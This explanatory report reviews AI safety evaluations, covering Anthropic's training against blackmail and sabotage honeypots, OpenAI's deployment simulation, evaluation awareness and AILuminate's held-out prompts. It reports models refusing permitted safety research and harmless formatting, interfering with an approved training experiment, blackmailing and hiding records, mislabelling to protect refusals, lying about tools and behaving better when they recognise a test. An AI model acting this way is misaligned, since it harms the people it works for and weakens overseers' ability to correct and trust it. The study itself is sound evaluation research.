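Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures occurred because most of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

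The researchers therefore tried to change what the model expects of AIs. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about its constitution, and they also generated fiction about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model, which has not yet learned to chat, on this material and then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training.

Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Training on a dataset that emphasized stories more lowered it from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure.

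The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, so these gains came from data less similar to the test than the advice data was. But the best of these models still chose blackmail in about one run in five, and the larger dataset was about 100 times the size of the advice dataset. The rates aren't comparable with the 22% and 1% for Sonnet 4, because these models started with much less training and the figures cover only blackmail.

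In experiments on a smaller model, the gains from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses. That stage used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiments don't show whether the gains would last through heavy training on coding or other skills.

More varied training tasks also helped. When the researchers added tool definitions and longer system prompts to ordinary chats about harmful requests, the honeypot scores improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for these requests.

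### How a test stops working as a detector

Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on honeypots risky because it can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose a model with a broad ethical weakness fails a honeypot test nine times in ten, while a sound model fails it one time in ten. A pass is then good evidence that a model is sound. If developers train both models on near-copies of the test until both almost always pass, they can no longer use it to tell the models apart or to check whether a later fix works.

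Anthropic considers direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak. The test then covers most of what needs fixing, so passing it means the problem is mostly gone. But a test for blackmail in a fictional company is valuable mainly for what it indicates about other situations, since no real user is likely to set up that exact one.

A honeypot test can also lose its value if models recognize it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, and misconduct on 100 honeypot prompts rose from zero to as much as 8% or 9%. By Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer used its honeypot suite as the main evidence on this kind of risk.

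Publishing the scenarios may have made them a weaker test of other companies' models too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small rerun of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, none of which took the harmful action. The paper suggests that companies' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and calls for harder, less public ones. But the experiment had only three runs per model in each condition, so it could easily have missed occasional misconduct. A model that blackmailed someone in 30% of runs would have about a one in three chance of not doing so in any of three runs.

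### Comparing the production models

Anthropic trained only two of its production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 test prompts. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has resorted to blackmail on the test.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the honeypots without training on anything that resembled them. Anthropic used advice data and other methods instead. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5, despite having nearly the same honeypot score, still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from the honeypots.

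This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the production models also differ in size and in many other parts of their training. Haiku 4.5 had trained on the honeypots too, but had the best score for misaligned behavior of any Claude model before Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also did better than earlier models on every measure of harmful autonomous action that Anthropic reported from its automated audits. Honeypot training evidently didn't prevent broader improvement, but may have contributed little to it.

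### How far the held-out assessment can be trusted

Kutasov and colleagues found their methods by trying many versions of the training data and comparing the results. They tested at least eight instructions for the honeypot responses alone. The honeypot test was held out from training, but they used its scores to make these choices, so it was not an independent test of the methods.

Luck in choosing the best version can't explain much of the gain. If all eight instructions had a true misalignment rate of 5% and each measurement had a standard error of 1 point, the lowest measured rate would be about 3.6% on average. That difference of 1.4 points is far smaller than a drop from 22% to 3%. A greater concern is that the chosen methods may work better on these three kinds of scenario than on others, which would require a different test to measure.

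The automated assessment is a different test, but Anthropic built it too, and all its conversations are simulated. Its scenarios come from researchers' ideas about what could go wrong, so both tests could miss a failure that nobody at the company has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior outside their scenarios. They also ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

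A Claude model also scores the transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later assessment, objects that the judges are very similar to the models they judge. Judge and model may therefore share blind spots.

### Outside tests and new scenarios

The UK AI Security Institute tested four models before the release of Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The institute found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 or an early version of Opus 4.5.

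This result is reassuring about the later models, but it can't show which training method worked better, because Opus 4.1 also passed and had trained on neither the honeypots nor the advice data. The test also wasn't fully independent of Anthropic's methods, since the institute built it on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, and used Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also often refused to do the research, especially when it involved making models less autonomous or less inclined to preserve themselves. A refusal doesn't count as sabotage, so a model can get a perfect score without doing the work. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the institute's researchers format some text because the text described their scenarios.

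New scenarios have revealed problems that the blackmail test doesn't cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK institute and other organizations, reports a search for failures in newer models. In one scenario, the model objects to a training experiment that its team has approved. In another, a company founder asks it to help hide a suspicious payment. In a third, it must judge whether another AI, which refused on ethical grounds, followed its operator's instructions. The model knows that a truthful label will be used to train such refusals away.

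| Model | Interfered with the experiment but told the team | Altered records to hide the payment | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |

None of these models secretly sabotaged the experiment, so the results don't show that the tendency behind the blackmail has returned. In the first and third scenarios, the models seem to act on moral objections rather than to protect themselves. Training that emphasizes ethical reasoning might encourage this, but the study did not compare models with and without such training.

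The rates also depend on details of the setup. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produced failures and chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider right. With a stricter definition of following instructions, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time.

The wrong labels are also relevant to the held-out assessment. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, still got 28% of the labels wrong when the prompt didn't mention how they would be used. A Claude judge may therefore be lenient toward conduct it approves of, even when the instructions call for a different verdict.

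Claude models have also failed outside simulations, by breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents in September 2026. One of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, also did unusually badly on simulated tests of the behaviors behind the incidents, such as recklessness and biased reasoning. Simulations can therefore detect such problems once researchers know what to look for, but Anthropic says it is still hard to build evaluations that predict how a model will behave in the real world.

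## Predicting deployed behavior from real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to predict how a new model will behave after release by giving it old conversations with real users instead of invented scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) calls this method deployment simulation and compares its predictions for three ChatGPT models with what those models did after release. It is one of the few studies to directly measure how well test results predict behavior in production.

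### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model that flags each kind of misbehavior. The share of responses it flags is the predicted rate.
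5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one response per conversation, so the simulation can't capture how users would have reacted to that response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used GPT-5 Thinking to check for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, unsafe answers about self-harm and lies about tools. The samples had to be large because these behaviors are rare. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses.

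A team with a written policy could use a version of the method that takes less work. The homework team, for instance, could run its old and new rules on last month's messages and have people label only the messages that the two rules classify differently. The other messages can't affect which rule is more accurate.

### Predicting whether a misbehavior will become more common

OpenAI's usual evidence on this question comes from Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with deployment simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

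Both methods use messages from real users, so this result is not evidence that real prompts predict better than synthetic ones. It does show that prompts selected for difficulty can mislead a team about how a model's deployed behavior is changing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such failures in deployment fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. A synthetic test set of deliberately hard cases could mislead a team in the same way.

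Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change for all three releases, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the 14 cases where the change was below the cutoff of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, which is little better than guessing. Small changes matter less for a release decision, but before release nobody knows which changes will be large.

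### Forecast rates compared with "no change"

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of behavior and model. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

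The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviors are always common and others always rare. For the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, and both methods have a median error of about 1.5.

Before analyzing the GPT-5.4 data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this "no change" forecast. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but not on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the largest successes and errors, in flagged responses per 100,000.

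| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that the behavior would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

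The test scored each forecast by its average loss,

loss = −[a × ln(f) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − f)],

where f is the forecast rate and a is the actual rate. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. Being wrong by a given factor costs more for a common behavior than for a rare one, so a few behaviors largely decided the result. Simulation lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and gained most on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, it would have been ahead on average. OpenAI has since noted that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

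A second registered test compared simulation with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. Simulation did better on six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

The team had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. The improvements therefore couldn't have been fitted to the results, but they came too late to inform a decision about whether to release the model. The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against "no change" and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts).

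### Separating changes in prompts from flaws in the simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users have started sending different messages or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old prompts ÷ replay on new prompts) × (replay on new prompts ÷ actual rate)

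The old prompts come from conversations with GPT-5.2 and the new ones from conversations with GPT-5.4. The first factor compares the same model in the same simulation on different prompts, so it measures the effect of changing the prompts. The second compares the same model on the same kind of prompts, so any difference comes from the simulated environment, such as a tool that works differently.

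Suppose a replay finds 10 cases per 100,000 responses on old prompts and 20 on new ones, and the actual rate is 40. Both factors are then one-half (10/20 and 20/40), so the forecast of 10 is a quarter of the actual rate. If the actual rate were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate responses and the software behind ChatGPT. A team that tests a model with perfectly realistic prompts could still get misleading results if it leaves out the product's system prompt or tools.

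Changes in prompts may have had only a small effect because the models came out only a few months apart and people used them in similar ways. A new tool or a new group of users could change the prompts much more. Misbehavior rates often varied more over time for the same model than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

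OpenAI now publishes these forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports median environment errors of 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for misalignment. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. For coding agents used inside the company, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use showed an increase of similar size.

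### How easily models recognize tests

A realistic environment also matters because a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated deployments.

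The traditional tests included a math competition, coding benchmarks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming. The detector relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Some of these tests use problems written by people, so synthetic data is not the only kind of test data that is easy to recognize.

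A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In the cheating and scheming tests, the model explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in production. It considered how it would be graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in production. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's recognition of a test increased misconduct, which shows that such awareness can affect behavior.

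Evaluation awareness is a form of distribution shift that a larger synthetic test set may not fix. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of synthetic prompts as tests, its measured misbehavior rate will be about 0.5%. If it classifies only 5% of real conversations as tests, its misbehavior rate in use will be about 4.8%. Adding prompts from the same generator would make the 0.5% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

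### Making synthetic tests more realistic

Better synthetic tests can reduce this shift. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) modifies Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. A copy of the tested model criticizes each message or tool result that the auditor model drafts, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the most realistic version.

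Realism was measured by how often the tested model chose a simulated transcript over a real one as the more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

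Revising audits helped more than making additional attempts. The researchers used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits with several branches, then picked the most realistic branch. Sonnet 4.6 chose that branch over real transcripts 18% of the time, compared with 28% for revised audits of the same scenarios. Picking the best branch brought no clear gain for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

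These gains may be somewhat overstated because copies of the same model suggested the changes, chose the winners and judged the final transcripts. An auditor could learn what that model rates as realistic without getting much closer to real use. But separate judges also found that the tested models were less likely to mention being in a test, so the improvement isn't limited to the measure the method optimized.

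Sometimes the task alone can make a model suspect a test. Souly and colleagues point out that many safety evaluations involve high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI models, so a well-informed model would have reason to be suspicious even in a perfect simulation. Ahlqvist and colleagues removed this clue by starting audits with the first messages from 50 real coding sessions. With any single method, the simulated sessions still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the environment still revealed that it was a test.

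More realism also changed which misbehavior appeared. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic scenarios no longer pushed it toward such actions. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate some problems and miss others.

Starting from real material may be more effective. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took public recordings of coding sessions, cut them partway through and had an auditor continue them toward a chosen situation, such as finding a colleague's password after the agent's own had stopped working. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judge chose these continuations 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time and scenarios written from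 scratch 29% of the time.

The continuations came from only ten sessions, and the judge belonged to the same model family as the auditor. The method also doesn't estimate how often an agent will misbehave in use, because the researchers chose the situations. The misbehavior appeared in 1% to 94% of audits, depending on the situation and the model.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Deployment simulation is harder for coding agents because their actions depend on files, programs and websites outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the results of tool calls.

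At first, a judge mistook the simulated continuation of a coding session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

The researchers had tuned the simulator and judge prompts over eight rounds, so 49.5% is a tuning score. In OpenAI's later reports, simulated sessions won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Those comparisons used a newer model as the judge, which may explain the drop.

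OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra also showed signs of recognizing a test in its chain of thought in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

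When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models expressed in their reasoning can't explain the improvement. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than Sol's, and the grader relies on that reasoning. Flags may have dropped partly because Astra's misbehavior is harder to detect.

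According to a reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models sometimes mention being tested after a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulated deployments.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its classifiers' thresholds. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

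Rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in production 63.9% of the time. These are good results for conversations that were two to three years old, but an outside evaluator relying on them would still often pick the wrong model.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, reports a similar experiment that also included GPT-5 and an older model, o3. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

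Predictions were much worse for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, so the two figures probably come from different kinds of averages. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a separate score designed for rare events.

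WildChat's contents help explain the difference. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The sample includes little of the long, tool-based work in which an agent could misreport what it has done.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average misalignment error from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion post and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, which covered fewer models. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, because a grader shown only a confident answer can't tell whether the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty.

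### A synthetic audit that gives almost the same ranking

The same post contains evidence in favor of synthetic tests. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each response contained anything misaligned. They compared the ranking with published results from Petri, whose conversations are entirely synthetic. For the 11 models in both, the rankings had a correlation of 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

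Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency toward safe behavior that also affects how models act in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts or poor judgment about what to refuse, in which case the agreement would be little evidence that either test measures deception or sabotage.

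Both tests also show a similar trend over time, so part of the agreement may reflect the models' release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model and might favor other OpenAI models, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll note. Repeating the experiment with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

The agreement between the rankings also does not show that Petri predicts behavior in production, because neither ranking was compared with production traffic from all four companies. When OpenAI's models were ranked separately for each kind of misbehavior, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of only 0.57. The overall rankings may be more reliable because they combine many kinds of misbehavior. As with the rebuilt image benchmarks, a test can rank models roughly correctly without predicting how often they will fail.

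### Rare failures, missing conversations and shared grading errors

A random sample of conversations is likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Anthropic could use ordinary traffic to measure false positives from its weapons classifiers but needed deliberate attacks to find out what the classifiers missed. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting the estimates, but this wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a tool the older model didn't have.

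The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success so far. Applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. But the behavior was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

Privacy limits which conversations a company can replay. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' apps and conversations with attached files. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the sample will contain too few of the conversations where some safety rules matter most.

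The grader's errors are harder to notice because the same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If it misses half of a model's lies, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 can match a measured rate of 100 even though the true rate is 200. Checking forecasts against production traffic therefore can't replace checking the grader against human judgment.

Only the company that runs a model can replay its recent conversations. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it is unclear whether it would predict the behavior of other companies' models as well as it predicts the behavior of OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to find out by comparing WildChat predictions with their own production traffic.

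## Keeping evaluation data untouched

A policy team can trust a test score only if it keeps some test data away from everyone who revises the policy. AILuminate, one of the largest attempts to do this for a safety test, measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons, the nonprofit industry association that runs it, keeps half of the 24,000 original English prompts secret.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

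In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Three contractors supplied the prompts. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems. A tenth of it is public, and MLCommons provides the rest on request. MLCommons grades systems on the official set, which it keeps confidential, and its contracts bar the suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else.

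To grade a system, MLCommons sends it the official prompts, and several language models judge whether each response violates a written standard. The score is the percentage that do. A system rates "Excellent" if its score is at most 0.1%. The other grades depend on a reference score, set by the weaker of the two best small open models. A system with at most half as many violations as the reference rates "Very Good", and one with at least three times as many rates "Poor". MLCommons also keeps the details of the judges secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same judges as a guard model and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

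The official MLCommons test gives developers an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Developers learn much less about individual prompts from these grades than they would from a list of errors, much as the Ladder limits what a contestant learns from a leaderboard. They also can't run the test on demand. But MLCommons scores many systems on the same prompts, and a developer can respond to one grade before submitting the next version, so the prompts can still influence development even though they are held out.

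### Would practice scores be higher than official ones?

Models tuned on the practice prompts should do better on the practice set than on the official set. A random split avoids distribution shift between the two sets, as it did for public and private scores on Kaggle. But Ghosh and colleagues left all results out of their paper, and there appears to be no published comparison of practice and official scores.

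The sets are large enough for a useful comparison. If a model gives violating responses to 2% of prompts, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, so a gap of 0.4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Within a single hazard, the gap would have to be about 1.2 points to be equally hard to attribute to chance.

Two details could distort the comparison. MLCommons trained some of its judges on responses to practice prompts, so they may be more accurate on that set. Suppliers could write several variants of one seed prompt, and Ghosh and colleagues say only that the split was random. If variants of the same seed ended up in both sets, a model tuned on the practice prompts would have an advantage on the official ones too, and the gap would understate overfitting.

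Neither set measures distribution shift. MLCommons warns on a results page that its prompts "are not real prompts". The developers of version 1.0 did not compare its prompts with those from a production system.

### Replacing old prompts

A secret test can still become outdated as models improve. MLCommons (2026) announced a system for replacing AILuminate's prompts when statistics show they no longer work well, for example because nearly every model passes them. It plans to use item response theory, a method used in standardized exams such as the SAT, to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. After each change, the system will check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, then request new prompts to fill any gaps. MLCommons also wants to record who wrote each prompt and why, and to have people review prompts that its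 automated judges find ambiguous. It was still building the first parts of this system in 2026.

MLCommons cites AILuminate's longevity score of 75 out of 100 on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks. The median across 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but an appendix by Ghosh and colleagues looks like an early version of it, so the two projects may share some assumptions.

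By mid-2026, MLCommons offered results in English and French and had a draft test of jailbreak resistance. Several leading models had "Good" or "Very Good" grades under ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. A good grade on the hidden prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model resists deliberate attacks, which the main benchmark doesn't cover.

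### How a test set leaks without anyone tuning on it

If somebody publishes test prompts, a web crawler may collect them and a developer may train on them without knowing it. Training on similar material can also raise a model's score, even if the model never saw the exact test prompts. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to encode and decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. It got 82% of ordinary English messages right with a shift of three, the most common version online, but only 34% with a shift of nine.

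Testing a model through its owner's API, the interface for sending it requests, also exposes the prompts, because the owner's servers receive all of them. MLCommons tests some systems under agreements that allow it to send thousands of harmful prompts without triggering abuse detection. After the first test, the prompts stay secret only if the owner doesn't keep them or train on them.

Patterns can also leak between two sets that share no prompts. If one model writes both the tuning prompts and the sealed prompts, the two sets will have similar phrasing and plots. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when the test data resembles its training data.

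The usual precautions each address only some of these routes:

| Leakage route | Canary string | Private hosting | Regular replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and pretraining | Helps developers remove the data and others detect it | Prevents publication by the host | Limits how long a leak matters |
| API logs | Helps only if the string is part of the prompts | Helps only if the model's owner can't read the prompts | Limits how long a leak matters |
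| Same generator for both sets | No effect | No effect | Helps only with a new source of prompts |

A canary string is a unique, random piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on a copy of those files. But a canary can't stop a developer from training on the data, and it fails if somebody copies the prompts without the string. Version 1.0 of AILuminate didn't include canaries.

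Evaluators can keep their prompts out of API logs by hosting the model privately on their own computers, but companies rarely hand over their best models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that uses a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it. The evaluator and the model's owner each check a signed fingerprint of the software on the machine before the evaluator sends its prompts and the owner sends its model.

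In a pilot announced in August 2026, the nonprofit AI auditor AVERI used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the responses. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

The pilot still required some trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, and Google's own services verified the software's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. A small policy team would find it easier to test an open model on its own hardware.

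### A protocol for one policy team

The homework team can protect its own test data without an enclave, provided that it tests a guard model it can run itself. It would follow these steps:

1. Group prompts by topic, template, seed and generating model, then put each group entirely in the tuning set or entirely in the sealed set.
2. Have people who didn't write the policy label the sealed set, without seeing the guard's verdicts.
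3. Write down the metrics, thresholds and minimum acceptable results.
4. Log every look at held-out scores, including who looked, which version they tested and what they saw.
5. Freeze the policy, the model version and any automated grader, then score the sealed set once.
6. Move the sealed set into the tuning data and prepare a new one.

Grouping keeps near-copies of tuning prompts out of the sealed set, as it does with PolicyGuard's template families. Those near-copies would raise the score without showing that the rule works on new messages.

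Software can find many such copies. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) break prompts into overlapping sequences of five characters. They count two prompts as near-duplicates if at least 80% of the sequences found in either prompt appear in both. If A matches B and B matches C, all three stay in one group. The researchers also run a test with an ordinary split by row, so they can estimate how much near-duplicates raise the score. Their main result still uses the split by row. The method also misses paraphrases, so the homework team should save the template and seed when it generates each prompt.

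If the team splits the data by topic, so that the sealed set contains only new topics, the score may be too low, since most users will ask about topics the team has already covered. The team can set aside some new templates on familiar topics and some entirely new topics, then report the two scores separately.

Using a different model to write some of the sealed prompts gives an early sign of distribution shift. If the rule scores 90% on new prompts from the original generator and 84% on prompts from another, its accuracy probably depends on how the prompts are written, though the second generator may also write harder prompts. When Goehausen and Sousa tested their detector by holding out one dataset at a time, it did much worse than average on a dataset built around role-playing.

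In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), two reviewers separately labeled 96 requests from a security test of AI agents, without knowing which model or attack each came from or how anyone else had labeled it. They agreed on all 96, and neither could have been simply endorsing a model's verdict. The labels could still be wrong, because two people can misread the same instructions.

Fixing choices in advance matters even for people who don't intend to cheat. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared published scores for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with the scores those models get under a range of prompts. Most published scores were above the median across prompts. Developers may simply have reported the prompt that worked best.

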